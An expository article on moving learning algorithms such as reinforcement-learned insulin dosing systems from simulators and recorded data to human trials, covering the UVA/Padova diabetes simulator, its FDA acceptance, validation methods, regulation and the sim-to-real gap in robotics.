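# Moving from synthetic benchmarks to human trials when validating learning algorithms

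## What a learning algorithm is tested on before it meets people

A learning algorithm is a program that takes its behaviour from data instead of from rules written by a programmer. Researchers and companies build such programs to dose insulin, drive prosthetic legs, time health messages on a phone and question patients. Developers begin with synthetic tests, meaning any test in which no real person interacts with the algorithm: runs on a simulator, standard benchmark tasks, recorded data and exchanges with simulated users. Eventually they have to let the program's output affect a real person, which is called the first exposure. Preparing for it is difficult because no synthetic test quite matches the people who come next.

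### An insulin dose learned from hospital records

Too little insulin leaves blood glucose high, which damages the body over years, and too much can push it dangerously low within hours. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe RL-DITR, a system that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. They built it from the records of 12,981 inpatients in Shanghai, covering 119,941 days of treatment. What could they know about its doses before a patient received one?

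RL-DITR has two parts. A patient model uses a patient's history to predict how glucose will move after a given dose. A policy, the rule an algorithm uses to choose an action from what it observes, then picks the dose, from 1 to 40 units. The policy was trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in general terms. At each decision time the program observes a state, takes an action and receives a number called the reward, and the action helps to determine the next state. Training shifts the policy towards actions that bring more total reward. In RL-DITR that total is $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma = 0.9$ discounts later rewards. A day has seven steps, so a reward a full day ahead counts a little under half as much as one now ($0.9^7 \approx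 0.48$).

Much depends on how the designers write the reward. In RL-DITR, each glucose reading gets a reward between −1 and 1, and every reading below 70 mg/dL (3.9 mmol/L), the usual threshold for low blood glucose, gets −1. A minor low of 68 therefore gets the same reward as an emergency at 35. Wang and colleagues also penalised the policy during training for straying from the treating clinician's dose, which keeps it near the range that doctors use.

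A reinforcement learner has to explore, by trying actions of uncertain value to learn about them, as well as exploit the actions that already look best. Gazi and colleagues point out that when a program interacts with people, the risk of harming them, burdening them or driving them away limits how much it can explore. RL-DITR explored on the patient model, where a bad dose hurts nobody. The drawback is that the policy learned partly from simulated patients. On test records, the model's glucose predictions were off by 2.13 mmol/L on average, about a third of the width of the target range (3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L).

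Wang and colleagues describe no further learning during their trial, which makes RL-DITR a frozen algorithm, one that no longer changes in use. A frozen policy still responds to the patient, since a new reading changes its input, but the rule that turns inputs into doses stays the same. An adaptive algorithm keeps revising that rule. Gazi and colleagues' example of a frozen algorithm is a program that trained entirely in simulation and then beat champion players of a racing game. Their adaptive examples are phone-based health programs that learn from each user's responses. Tests of a frozen policy examine the same policy patients will get, whereas tests of an adaptive algorithm examine a starting point and a learning procedure. Even procedures with good long-run guarantees can perform very poorly for the first participants, when data are few.

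### The usual order of tests

Medical developers follow a rough sequence, in which each test brings the algorithm closer to real patients.

| Test | What the algorithm works on | Who is exposed to what |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark or simulator | Equations or set tasks that stand in for a body or a machine | Nobody |
| Recorded data | Past cases in which other people made the decisions | Nobody to the output; the people in the records to some loss of privacy |
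| Simulated users | Programs that imitate patients or clinicians | Nobody |
| Silent trial | Live cases, with the output hidden | Patients to their ordinary care, and to the use of their data |
| Supervised first trial | A few patients, with a professional who can refuse each output | Patients to whatever the professional lets through |
| Comparative trial | Larger groups, usually split at random | One group to the algorithm, the other to usual care |

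Some studies test a learning algorithm only on simulated patients. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025) describes a learned insulin controller that made a decision every three minutes for virtual adults, each simulated for 44 days. Its developers ran no experiments on real patients because insulin dosing is safety-critical.

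Recorded data come from real patients, but those patients were responding to doses that the new algorithm did not choose. Developers therefore use off-policy evaluation, which estimates how a new policy would perform from data recorded under another policy. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* applies this method to a policy learned from 5,228 patients, before any patient had received a dose from it. On 920 further patients, the policy's estimated reward was 0.0, against −1.29 for the clinicians. On an external group of 649 patients, the figures were −0.63 and −1.02, so the policy's estimated advantage fell from 1.29 to 0.39.

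Simulated users model behaviour as well as physiology. The diabetes simulator of Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, models whether the patient follows each recommended dose or meal. The last test before people are first exposed to the algorithm is a silent trial, which runs it on live cases but keeps its output from anyone who could act on it. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, which lays out a similar sequence for heart-rhythm drugs, calls for a "locked" (frozen) model at this stage.

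RL-DITR took a shorter route to patients. After the tests on records, Wang and colleagues compared it with 15 physicians on 226 past dosing decisions, using doses set by three specialists as the reference. The system's doses differed from the reference by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior physicians and 0.95 for senior physicians. This comparison measures agreement with experts, not the effect the doses would have had on patients' glucose. The article describes no silent trial. In May 2022, in what the article calls a deployment study, endocrinologists at the bedside judged 40 of the system's plans and treated patients with those they accepted. The system's plans had therefore reached patients by May, before the formal trial opened on 28 June.

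In that trial, 16 inpatients received doses from RL-DITR for up to five days. A physician confirmed the doses twice daily and could reject any of them; physicians adopted 90.2 percent. Mean daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and no patient had a severe low. However, the trial had no comparison group, and patients admitted for glucose control would probably have improved under a doctor's dosing too. The absence of severe lows is also limited evidence of safety, because even if each patient had a 17 percent risk of one, a group of 16 would have had none about one time in twenty.

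A comparative trial answers the first of these worries. In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 149 inpatients at three Chinese hospitals to insulin dosing by senior physicians or by a different system, which Chen, Chen and colleagues had introduced in *Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control* (2023). Patients in the system's group spent 76.4 percent of the time in the target glucose range, against 73.6 percent in the physicians' group. The confidence interval for the difference ran from −2.7 to 8.0 percentage points, entirely above the preset limit of −6 for calling the system no worse. Physicians reviewed the system's recommendations and adopted 752 of 760, but the adoption rate alone doesn't show whether the doses were nearly always sensible or the review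 had become a formality.

### Drug phases and ethics boards

The sequence borrows much from drug development. After laboratory and animal studies, researchers give a drug to a small number of people in phase 1, mainly to check for harm and find a tolerable dose. In phase 2, they look for signs of benefit and keep checking safety, still at small scale. In phase 3, they test efficacy in large groups, usually against an existing treatment or a placebo, and in phase 4 they monitor for problems once the drug is on the market. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Drug Development Lifecycle* notes that newer trial designs let the phases overlap.

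Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, match the stages of testing algorithms to those of testing drugs. Computer-based evaluation corresponds to preclinical work, early live use to phases 1 and 2, and large comparative trials to phase 3. The silent trial has no drug equivalent, because a drug acts once it is inside a patient, whereas a program can compute a dose that nobody gives. Algorithms have that advantage, but they also have the disadvantage that they can change during evaluation. A drug's composition stays the same from one phase to the next, while developers may update a program between trials, or it may keep learning during one. Vasey and colleagues count this among the main difficulties of evaluating such systems, along with the fact that the result depends on both the program and the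 clinician who uses it.

An ethics board, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, must approve research on human subjects. Before recruitment starts, it reads the study plan, weighs the risks to participants against the expected benefits, and checks what participants will be told before they consent. It can ask for changes or refuse approval. The plan should include any stopping rules, which are conditions fixed in advance under which the investigators halt a session or the whole trial. For a comparative trial, the board also looks for equipoise, which is genuine uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better.

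A review board's requirements depend on the stage of testing. For RL-DITR, the ethics committee waived consent for the use of old records, but every participant in the bedside study and the trial gave written consent. Silent trials, which fall between these stages, typically qualify for a faster form of review in the United States, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*. The board must still determine whether the program counts as a medical device, which would bring further oversight.

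### From one setting to another

Each move down the table relies on the inference that an algorithm that did well in setting A will be safe in setting B. This holds only if the differences between the two settings do not matter for the harm in question. A simulator with a crude model of meals might be good enough for testing overnight doses, when most people eat nothing, but useless for testing doses at dinner. A test result therefore needs a context of use, meaning the exact question the test is used to answer and the decision that depends on the answer.

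RL-DITR's evidence was much better suited to inpatients than to outpatients. The training records came from inpatients on uniform hospital meals, 92 percent of them Han Chinese. The trial took place at one of the hospitals that had supplied the records, again with standard meals, and excluded people with acute complications of diabetes. Wang and colleagues had in effect chosen a trial setting that resembled the training setting, which is often easier than building a better training setting. Using the same policy for outpatients at home would reintroduce differences between the two. A check on the records of 27 outpatients showed little more than that the system could produce recommendations for them.

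Roboticists have a precise vocabulary for this problem. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, use "reality gap" for the mismatch between the simulated and the real environment. The performance gap, or sim-to-real gap, is the resulting mismatch in how an algorithm performs:

$$G = |J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|$$

Here $J$ is the expected total discounted reward of policy $\pi$ in each environment. $G$ can be small even when the environments differ a lot, provided the policy is robust to the differences. $G$ can also be large when the environments differ only slightly, because a policy may score well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's errors. Training reinforces whatever earns high reward, including behaviour that earns it only because the simulator is wrong, so a good score on the simulator used for training is weaker evidence than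 the same score on an independent one. Because $J$ is an average, it could be nearly the same in both environments even if a rare, severe harm occurred in only one.

An algorithm that meets safety targets on the patients it was trained on can miss them on other patients. Kwon and colleagues took eight algorithms designed to respect safety limits and trained each on a single simulated patient per age group and type of diabetes. The targets were glucose in range more than 80 percent of the time and a risk score below 5. Seven of the eight met both targets on their training patients. On unseen patients in the same simulator, none of the eight met either target, and time in range for those seven fell by 8 to 13 percentage points. The eighth performed poorly on both sets of patients. Training on one patient is an extreme choice, so the size of the drop won't carry over to a system trained on thousands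 of records. Still, the drop occurred even though the same equations described every patient and only bodily parameters such as insulin sensitivity differed.

A simulator's physics or physiology may also be wrong. Aljalbout and colleagues mention batteries, which robot simulators rarely model. As the voltage drops, so does the force a motor can deliver, and a movement that worked in simulation falls short. Insulin simulators have comparable omissions, including illness, exercise and unannounced meals.

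Timing is easier to overlook. RL-DITR sorts each day's records into seven periods, such as before and after breakfast, and treats everything within a period as simultaneous, although events on a ward happen at irregular times. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) isolates this difference using a simple grid world and a diabetes simulator, both modified so that decisions come at irregular intervals.

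Simulators usually represent humans as simple agents with preset movement patterns and basic responses, and a policy can learn to exploit those assumptions. Real users may ignore advice or delete the app. Clinicians' responses can also change over time. In the RL-DITR bedside study, they adopted more of the system's plans at a second review, after some weeks of working with it, than at the first.

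The last kind of difference comes from the algorithm's own actions. In recorded data, every glucose reading follows a doctor's dose. Once the policy is dosing, each reading follows the policy's previous dose, and a small error can lead to states that doctors seldom allow and the records hardly cover. Insulin makes this worse because it acts slowly. A second dose given before the first has finished working adds to its effect (stacking), and the resulting low blood glucose occurs later.

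Kwon and colleagues tried to catch such delayed lows with a filter between the policy and the patient. A separate model forecasts glucose for each candidate dose, and the filter steers the policy away from doses whose forecast falls below a threshold set higher than the danger line of 70 mg/dL. Suppose that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the forecast never overestimates glucose by more than $\varepsilon$ over the forecast period. Kwon and colleagues prove that if the threshold is $70 + \varepsilon$, any dose that passes keeps true glucose at or above 70 over that period with at least the same probability. In simulation the filter increased time in range by up to 14 points, though in patients without a pump it made glucose more variable for three of the eight algorithms. The proof is sound, but the guarantee depends on $\varepsilon$ and $\alpha$ holding for real patients, and the forecaster's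 error was measured only in simulated ones.

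## How simulated patients are built and checked

The reliability of a safety result from simulated patients depends on how closely those patients resemble real ones. Researchers have tried to check this resemblance for insulin dosing, and their work is well documented. People with type 1 diabetes produce almost no insulin themselves. In a closed-loop system, or artificial pancreas, a sensor under the skin measures glucose, a control algorithm computes an insulin dose, and a pump delivers it without anyone approving each dose. In January 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a simulator of type 1 diabetes from the Universities of Virginia and Padova, the UVA/Padova simulator, in place of animal trials for testing closed-loop insulin control.

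### One body and one meal

The simulator represents a body as a set of well-mixed pools, with equations for the flow between them. Visentin (2016), in *In Silico Testing of Artificial Pancreas and New Type 1 Diabetes Treatments*, gives the equations in full. Two of them track glucose:

$$\dot G_p = EGP + Ra - U_{ii} - E - k_1 G_p + k_2 G_t$$

$$\dot G_t = -U_{id} + k_1 G_p - k_2 G_t$$

Here $G_p$ is the glucose in the blood and in tissues that exchange with it quickly, and $G_t$ is the glucose in slower tissues such as muscle. The liver adds glucose at the rate $EGP$, and a meal adds it at the rate $Ra$. The brain and red blood cells use it at a constant rate, $U_{ii}$. The kidneys excrete some ($E$) once the level passes a threshold. Muscle and fat take up $U_{id}$, which rises with insulin, and the $k$ terms move glucose between the two pools. Insulin also restrains the liver:

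$$EGP = k_{p1} - k_{p2} G_p - k_{p3} X_L$$

where $X_L$ is a delayed insulin signal and $k_{p3}$ measures how strongly this person's liver responds to it.

*In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) traces what happens after a meal of 75 grams of carbohydrate, with 5 units of insulin given just before it. The food enters the stomach as a solid, turns to liquid and empties into the gut at a rate that depends on how much the stomach still holds. Part of it then reaches the blood as glucose, at a rate written $Ra$. The insulin starts under the skin, where clusters of its molecules separate and pass slowly into the blood. It acts on liver and muscle only after a further delay, so blood glucose rises first and falls later. If the dose was too big, glucose drops below its starting level some hours after the meal.

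The same meal and dose produced three different curves in three virtual subjects. Among the simulator's 100 adults, one unit of insulin covers between 4.6 and 21.1 grams of carbohydrate. For 75 grams, the adult at one extreme needs about 16 units and the adult at the other needs fewer than 4, so 5 units is far too little for the first and too much for the second.

A controller under test receives a simulated sensor reading instead of the true blood glucose value. Real sensors measure glucose in the fluid between cells, which lags behind blood glucose, so the simulator adds a lag, a calibration error and random noise in which each error resembles the one before. The controller uses the reading to choose a dose, a model of a commercial pump delivers it in discrete steps, and the simulator advances the equations to the next reading. According to *Diabetes Technology*, a 2012 review, simulating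 one subject for a full day takes under two seconds. Simulating a day for all 300 virtual subjects would therefore take less than ten minutes.

Kovatchev and colleagues checked the sensor model against 56 real sensors worn by 28 patients. Errors were at most 10 mg/dL in 68.5 percent of the real readings and 66.7 percent of the simulated ones, and the difference between the two error distributions was not statistically significant. This comparison covers how often errors of each size occur, but not their order. Order affects insulin dosing because ten slightly high readings in a row can lead a controller to give more excess insulin than ten readings whose errors cancel out.

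### Three hundred virtual subjects

To simulate a particular person, the modellers need values for the equations' 26 free parameters. Glucose and insulin concentrations alone do not determine these values, because fast absorption with fast uptake can produce much the same glucose curve as slow absorption with slow uptake. *In silico assessment of biomedical products* (Viceconti, Cobelli and colleagues, 2017) reports that the additional data came from a study done to investigate "youth pills" in elderly people, in which 204 volunteers without diabetes took a meal test with three chemical tracers. The tracers made it possible to estimate separately how fast glucose arrived from food, how fast the liver made it and how fast the tissues used it.

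The modellers computed the average of the 204 parameter sets and their covariance matrix, which records how the parameters vary together. They then drew 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children at random from distributions with that covariance. Drawing each parameter independently would have produced combinations that no real body has.

None of the 204 volunteers had diabetes, though. Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014), in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, explain that the modellers kept the healthy volunteers' covariance matrix and changed some averages. For example, they raised the liver's resting glucose production, and made children more sensitive to insulin than adults and adolescents less sensitive. They also replaced the pancreas's insulin with insulin from a pump. The variety among the 2008 virtual patients thus depended on the assumption that people with type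 1 diabetes differ from one another in the same way as healthy people do.

Kovatchev and colleagues list three checks of the virtual subjects against data from people with diabetes. The simulator had to reproduce the spread of patients' correction factors (how far one unit of insulin lowers glucose), glucose traces from children in a clinical trial, and glucose traces from adults in whom researchers had induced moderate lows. Their article gives no figures for how closely the simulator matched these data.

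### What the FDA accepted

Before 2008, developers had to show that a closed-loop system was safe and workable in animals such as dogs or pigs. The device company Medtronic tested its system in 8 dogs and later in 10 people. Kovatchev and colleagues argued that a large simulated population would reflect the differences between patients better than a handful of animals.

According to *The FDA Accepted Uva/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Cobelli, 2022), the FDA accepted the simulator on 18 January 2008. It did so only for preclinical testing of control strategies for the artificial pancreas, as a substitute for animal trials. On 17 April the agency granted an investigational device exemption, which permits a clinical study of an unapproved device, for a closed-loop trial at Virginia. The evidence that the trial's control algorithm was safe and effective came entirely from simulation. An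 ethics committee in Padova approved a trial on the same basis on 20 May.

Later articles often call the simulator "FDA-approved", a description that Kovatchev and colleagues had called premature. They also stressed that good results in simulation do not guarantee good results in people, and that simulation is a prerequisite for clinical trials and cannot replace them. Dalla Man and colleagues add that the FDA accepted the simulator for single-meal scenarios only. Passing therefore qualified a controller for a supervised trial in people but did not show that it was safe for daily use.

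Simulation, which replaced testing on dogs, allows tests that nobody could run on a patient. Kovatchev and colleagues simulated a pump that jams at its maximum rate of 150 units an hour, in subjects who start at a steady 110 mg/dL. A subject with very high insulin sensitivity reached 70 mg/dL after 37.5 minutes, by which time the pump had delivered about 94 units, roughly two days' insulin for the average virtual adult. A subject with very low sensitivity took over two hours. A trial team can use these times to estimate how quickly it would have to notice the fault.

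A dog's body contains every process that affects its glucose, including those no one has thought of, whereas a simulator contains only what its builders put in. *Validation in diabetic rats of a fully automated insulin delivery system* (2025) still tested its controller in animals for roughly this reason, arguing that no set of simulated scenarios covers all the disturbances of a real test. Viceconti and colleagues argue that an animal model isn't more realistic just because it is alive, and that both kinds of model should be judged by how well they predict effects in humans. That criterion seems right, but in 2008 there was little published evidence that the simulator met it.

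Outside testing made up for some of this. Developers in the research consortium submitted their controllers to the Jaeb Center, which held a full copy of the simulator, ran the virtual trials and answered yes, no or revise. Between March 2008 and August 2014, it evaluated 140 versions of algorithms from about 16 projects. This makes selective reporting harder than when developers report only their own simulation results. But with an average of nearly nine versions per project, developers could also adjust a controller until it suited these particular virtual subjects, so a pass after revisions is weaker evidence than a pass at the first attempt.

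### Too few lows

The 2008 version turned out to underestimate hypoglycaemia (low blood glucose), the harm that matters most in a first trial. According to *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system*, this was the reason for a revision, which the modellers submitted to the FDA in April 2013. Experiments that held patients' insulin high had shown that insulin's effect on glucose uptake paradoxically grows as glucose falls below a certain level. In the old equations it did not. Dalla Man and colleagues changed the uptake term to

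$$U_{id} = \frac{[V_{m0} + V_{mx} X (1 + r_1 \cdot risk)]\, G_t}{K_{m0} + G_t}$$

where $X$ is insulin's action on the tissues. The $risk$ term is zero at or above the patient's resting glucose, grows as glucose drops, and stops growing at 60 mg/dL. They also added glucagon, the hormone that prompts the liver to release glucose during a low, and reduced the average resting level from 140 to 120 mg/dL to match recent trials.

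Dalla Man and colleagues checked the new glucose uptake term on 32 patients whose glucose researchers had lowered steadily to 50 mg/dL. They fitted a simplified model to the data above 60 mg/dL, and its predictions below 60 were lower than the patients' measured glucose. They had expected this because the simplified model left out the body's defences against low glucose. Their explanation is plausible, but the check could not separate the effect of those defences from that of an error in the new term.

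A stricter test followed in 2014, and Visentin gives the full account. It used 24 adults with type 1 diabetes in Charlottesville, Padova and Montpellier. Each spent two 22-hour sessions in hospital, one on their usual pump settings and one with a closed-loop algorithm, and ate a dinner of about 71 grams of carbohydrate and a breakfast of about 53 grams each time. That gave 96 glucose traces after meals. For every trace, the researchers gave all 100 virtual adults the same food and the same insulin as the real patient, then picked the virtual adult with the best fit:

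$$FIT = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{\sum_k (G^{meas}_k - G^{sim}_k)^2}{\sum_k (G^{meas}_k - \bar G^{meas})^2}}$$

A perfect match scores 1, and a flat line at the patient's own average scores 0. The exercise used both versions of the simulator.

| Measure | Real patients | 2008 version | 2013 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean glucose (mg/dL) | 156.9 | 155.9 | 157.3 |
| Time above 180 mg/dL | 33.9% | 32.7% | 33.4% |
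| Time below 70 mg/dL | 4.0% | 2.5% | 6.2% |
| Number of lows | 37 | 19 | 32 |
| Clinically acceptable match during lows | – | 40.7% | 86.4% |

The old version produced about half as many lows as the patients had. A comparison of averages would have missed this, because its mean glucose was off by only 1 mg/dL. The test was lenient, since it matched each patient's trace to the closest of 100 virtual adults after the trace was known. Even so, the closest virtual adult often failed to go low when the patient did.

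The 2013 version did much better, though its virtual adults spent about 50% more time below 70 than the patients did, and the area between their glucose curve and the 70 line was nearly double. Overstating low glucose is the safer error when screening out dangerous controllers, but it could still cause developers to reject a good controller or train one that gives too little insulin.

Other mismatches concern the virtual subjects. On average, the best match differed from the real patient by 18 percent in body weight and 67 percent in carbohydrate ratio. Visentin attributes much of the difference in carbohydrate ratio to patients whose own ratio was wrong for them, and finds that 14 of the 23 patients with the largest differences would have done better with a ratio closer to the virtual one. More seriously, no single virtual adult could match the same person's glucose after both dinner and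 breakfast. The comparison showed that, for almost any glucose trace after one meal, the virtual population contains someone who responds similarly. It did not test whether the simulator can predict a given patient's next day. It also did not test whether low glucose is as common in the whole virtual population as in real life, because the simulated figures come from the selected matches.

The trouble with breakfast led Visentin to fit the model to 141 day-long traces from 47 patients. The fit was satisfactory only after Visentin allowed both food absorption and insulin sensitivity to change between meals. Until then, a virtual subject who ate three identical meals had three identical responses. *UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day* (Visentin et al., 2018) describes the version that extends the simulator to full days. Its daily patterns of insulin sensitivity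 come from tracer studies of 20 patients, whom Visentin had sorted into seven patterns, about three to a pattern.

### A general method for judging models

The FDA had to judge the simulator without a standard for such cases. Ten years later, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published one for medical devices, V&V 40. FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) sets out a framework in which the evidence a model needs depends on the risk of relying on it. Mezher's *Computational modeling and simulation* (2022) describes the draft of this guidance as heavily based on V&V 40. The agency defines credibility as trust in a model's predictive capability, based on all the available evidence. On its research pages, the FDA says manufacturers' evidence of credibility is often insufficient or inconsistent.

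An assessment starts with the question the developer wants to answer and the model's context of use. For the first closed-loop trials, the question was roughly whether a controller was safe enough to try on a few patients in hospital, and developers used a simulator instead of an animal study to answer it. The same simulation may not be able to show whether patients can use that controller at home for three months.

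The next step is to assess the risk of relying on the model, which depends on influence and consequence. Influence is the weight of the model's output relative to the other evidence. In April 2008 it was about as high as it can be, since there was no other preclinical evidence for the algorithm. Consequence is the harm that would follow from a wrong decision. A severe low can cause seizures or death, but trained staff can catch one early. In the 24-patient study, staff drew blood every 30 minutes after meals, and every 15 minutes when a low had begun or looked imminent. This supervision makes a simulator error less dangerous, so the simulator needs less supporting evidence than the same simulator would need if staff weren't present.

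Verification checks whether the software solves its equations correctly. A developer can halve the time step and see whether the curve changes, or check that no carbohydrate is lost between stomach and blood. A simulator can pass every such check and still describe human bodies badly. Validation therefore compares the output with real measurements, ideally ones the modellers did not use to build the model, under conditions close to the context of use. The 96 meal traces are good validation evidence for questions about one meal on a ward.

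The last component is uncertainty, meaning how much the answer could change because of what the modellers don't know precisely. Large simulated samples can be misleading here. To study whether patients could safely dose insulin from a glucose sensor without finger-prick tests, the Padova group simulated 40,000 cases. According to Cobelli, the group combined 200 physiologies with 100 patterns of behaviour, then doubled the number to include patients who cannot feel low blood glucose coming on. Simulating more cases reduces random error but doesn't correct the equations. If the equations make low blood glucose too rare, the simulation will underestimate its rate however many cases it includes.

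This matters most for rare harms. Viceconti and colleagues recommend simulation for events that an ordinary trial would probably miss. A trial of 100 patients has about a 37 percent chance of missing a harm that affects one patient in a hundred. But the rare virtual patients come from the edges of a distribution that the modellers estimated from 204 people. Since 2013 they have also discarded draws beyond the 95th percentile of distance from the average, which removes impossible bodies and perhaps some real but unusual patients.

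### Recent changes in regulation

The 2023 guidance covers models based on physics or known mechanisms, which include the UVA/Padova equations. It does not apply to standalone machine-learning models, as MedTech Intelligence points out in *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*, so it would not cover a patient model learned from hospital records, such as the one used to train RL-DITR.

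*Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, an FDA draft from January 2025, applies similar reasoning to AI models, but for drugs and biological products. The Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) summarises it as a seven-step process that again starts from the question and the context of use, and bases the amount of evidence required on the model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision. In April 2025 the FDA also announced a plan to phase out required animal tests for monoclonal antibodies and some other drugs, with computer models of toxicity among the alternatives. These changes make it easier to submit a model to the regulator instead of an animal study, but leave open how a developer should validate a simulator used to train a policy.

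### Learned policies and unchecked states

The first trials used conventional controllers. The one in the April 2008 application used model-predictive control, which forecasts glucose with a simple model and picks the doses with the best forecast. Researchers now train and test reinforcement learners on the same family of simulators. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (2026) reports a controller that combines deep reinforcement learning with model-predictive control, tested on 10 virtual adults and 10 virtual children. The experiments ran on Simglucose, an open-source copy with 30 virtual subjects, though the article presents the simulator's FDA status as a mark of its reliability. The FDA accepted a particular simulator for a particular purpose, and that acceptance does not extend to copies. One practical reason for using a copy, noted in *Shortcomings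 in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting* (2024), is that the proprietary version only accepts algorithms built in one company's software.

Using the original would not remove the deeper problem. Let $e(s)$ be the size of the simulator's error in state $s$, where the state includes current glucose, the insulin still active and the food still in the gut. Validation estimates the average error over the states that came up in the validation trials, with frequencies $d_{val}(s)$. A new policy $\pi$ visits states with different frequencies, $d_\pi(s)$. If no state is more than $C$ times as frequent under the policy as in the trials, then

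$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_\pi}[e(s)] \le C \cdot \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{val}}[e(s)]$$

Suppose the simulator is wrong by 40 mg/dL in states that made up 1 percent of the validation data. Those states add only 0.4 mg/dL to the average validation error, which is easy to miss. If the policy spends 20 percent of its time in those states, they add 8 mg/dL to the average error under that policy. If the policy reaches states that never occurred in the trials, no finite $C$ exists and the validation result puts no limit on the error.

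Any new controller changes the frequencies somewhat. A conventional one tends to change them less because its designers start from familiar insulin therapy, a steady background dose with extra insulin at meals. A reinforcement learner may learn quite different dosing patterns if they earn more simulated reward. For example, training on the 2008 version with a reward for keeping glucose low but above 70 mg/dL would have favoured doses too aggressive for real people, because the virtual patients had low glucose too rarely. The simulator would then have scored those doses as safe.

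The 2014 comparison gave its virtual adults the same insulin doses that real patients had received. This is a fair test of the model of the body, but it does not cover a live controller. When a controller sets the doses, errors in simulated glucose affect later doses, which in turn affect simulated glucose. Replaying recorded doses cannot show whether this feedback will correct a small error or amplify it, as can happen when the controller responds too strongly to a delayed reading.

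In the single-meal versions, a virtual patient's insulin sensitivity never changes, so an algorithm that learns from each day's results never has to adjust to a change in it. Visentin therefore added daily variation before testing an adaptive controller over a simulated month.

Developers can record the states and dose sequences that a policy produces in simulation, compare them with those in the validation trials, and either restrict the policy to the range the trials covered or collect human data beyond it. This comparison will not reveal a process missing from the simulator's equations. For example, the patients in Visentin's 47-person data set exercised in the afternoon, and Visentin had to exclude those hours because the simulator did not model physical activity. A high score on that simulator is therefore no evidence about how a policy would dose someone during or after exercise.

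## Measuring and correcting the gap between simulation and reality

Comparing the insulin simulator with real patients required hospital stays and frequent blood tests. A robotics laboratory can run the same policy in a simulator and on a real machine in one afternoon, and a failure usually means no more than a dropped cup. Roboticists have therefore measured the sim-to-real gap much more often than medical researchers have. They know a fair amount about its causes and have a statistical method for correcting simulated results with a small number of real ones.

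### Where the gap comes from

Contact between objects is among the hardest things to simulate. When a gripper closes on a cup, its pads deform, the friction changes with the speed of any sliding, and the contact can suddenly switch from sticking to slipping. Aljalbout and colleagues explain that simulators save time by using simpler models, for example by treating contact as a few points or as springs between surfaces. Even a small resulting error in the forces can determine whether the cup stays in the gripper or falls. Simulating a walking robot or a prosthetic leg involves the same difficulty at every step.

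Simulated sensors tend to have simpler errors than real ones. Many simulators take a perfect measurement and add random noise of a fixed size, whereas a real depth camera gets less accurate with distance and loses patches of the image at the edges of objects. Real errors also persist from one moment to the next, as they do in glucose sensors, so a policy can't average them away as it could in simulation.

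Delay is another source of the gap. In most simulators a motor produces the requested force at once, but a real command first passes through communication links, filters and power electronics, and manufacturers often give users no access to some of these components. With a total delay of 50 milliseconds, a robot hand moving at one metre per second is five centimetres from its position in the policy's data. A policy trained without delays may correct the same error twice, overshoot and start to oscillate. Slow-acting insulin causes the same kind of fault over hours.

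Policies that use cameras also depend on how things look, and simulators often leave out lens flare, uneven lighting and fine surface texture. *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Yang, Eppner and colleagues, 2025) cites drops in success rates of 30 to 50 percent from changes in lighting and camera position, and as high as 24 to 30 percent when policies move from simulation to reality.

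Even safety measures can widen the gap. Laboratories often give a real robot safeguards that the simulated one lacked, such as virtual walls or a gradual stop when communication fails, and the policy then encounters situations it was not trained on. The same could happen to an insulin policy if a trial team adds a maximum dose at the last minute.

### How training widens it

Even if a simulator's errors average zero across policies, training still produces overestimates, because it keeps the policy with the highest score, and errors have usually raised that score. Suppose 100 policies would each succeed half of the time in reality, and the simulator's errors average zero with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The highest of the 100 scores would be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the selected policy would score about 75 percent in simulation but succeed 50 percent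 of the time on the real robot.

*Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the general result. Let $\theta$ be a policy's parameters, $\xi$ the physical parameters that the designers don't know exactly, such as mass or friction, and $J(\theta, \xi)$ the policy's performance under them. Training maximises $\hat J_n(\theta)$, an average over $n$ sampled values of $\xi$. Then

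$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_\theta \hat J_n(\theta)\Big] \ge \max_\theta \mathbb{E}\big[J(\theta, \xi)\big]$$

The left side is the score reported in training, averaged over possible samples. The right side is the best average performance that any single policy could achieve over the same range of conditions. The inequality holds because the maximum is always at least the score of any one policy, so its average is at least that policy's average. The difference between the two sides is the simulation optimisation bias, which shrinks as $n$ grows. However, even a very large $n$ removes the bias only relative to the conditions the simulator can represent.

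Simulator errors are often systematic, so a learner can exploit them repeatedly. In *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019), virtual robots learned to navigate to a given point indoors. The simulator let robots slide along walls after hitting them, and the policies learned to take shortcuts by sliding, which do not work in a real building.

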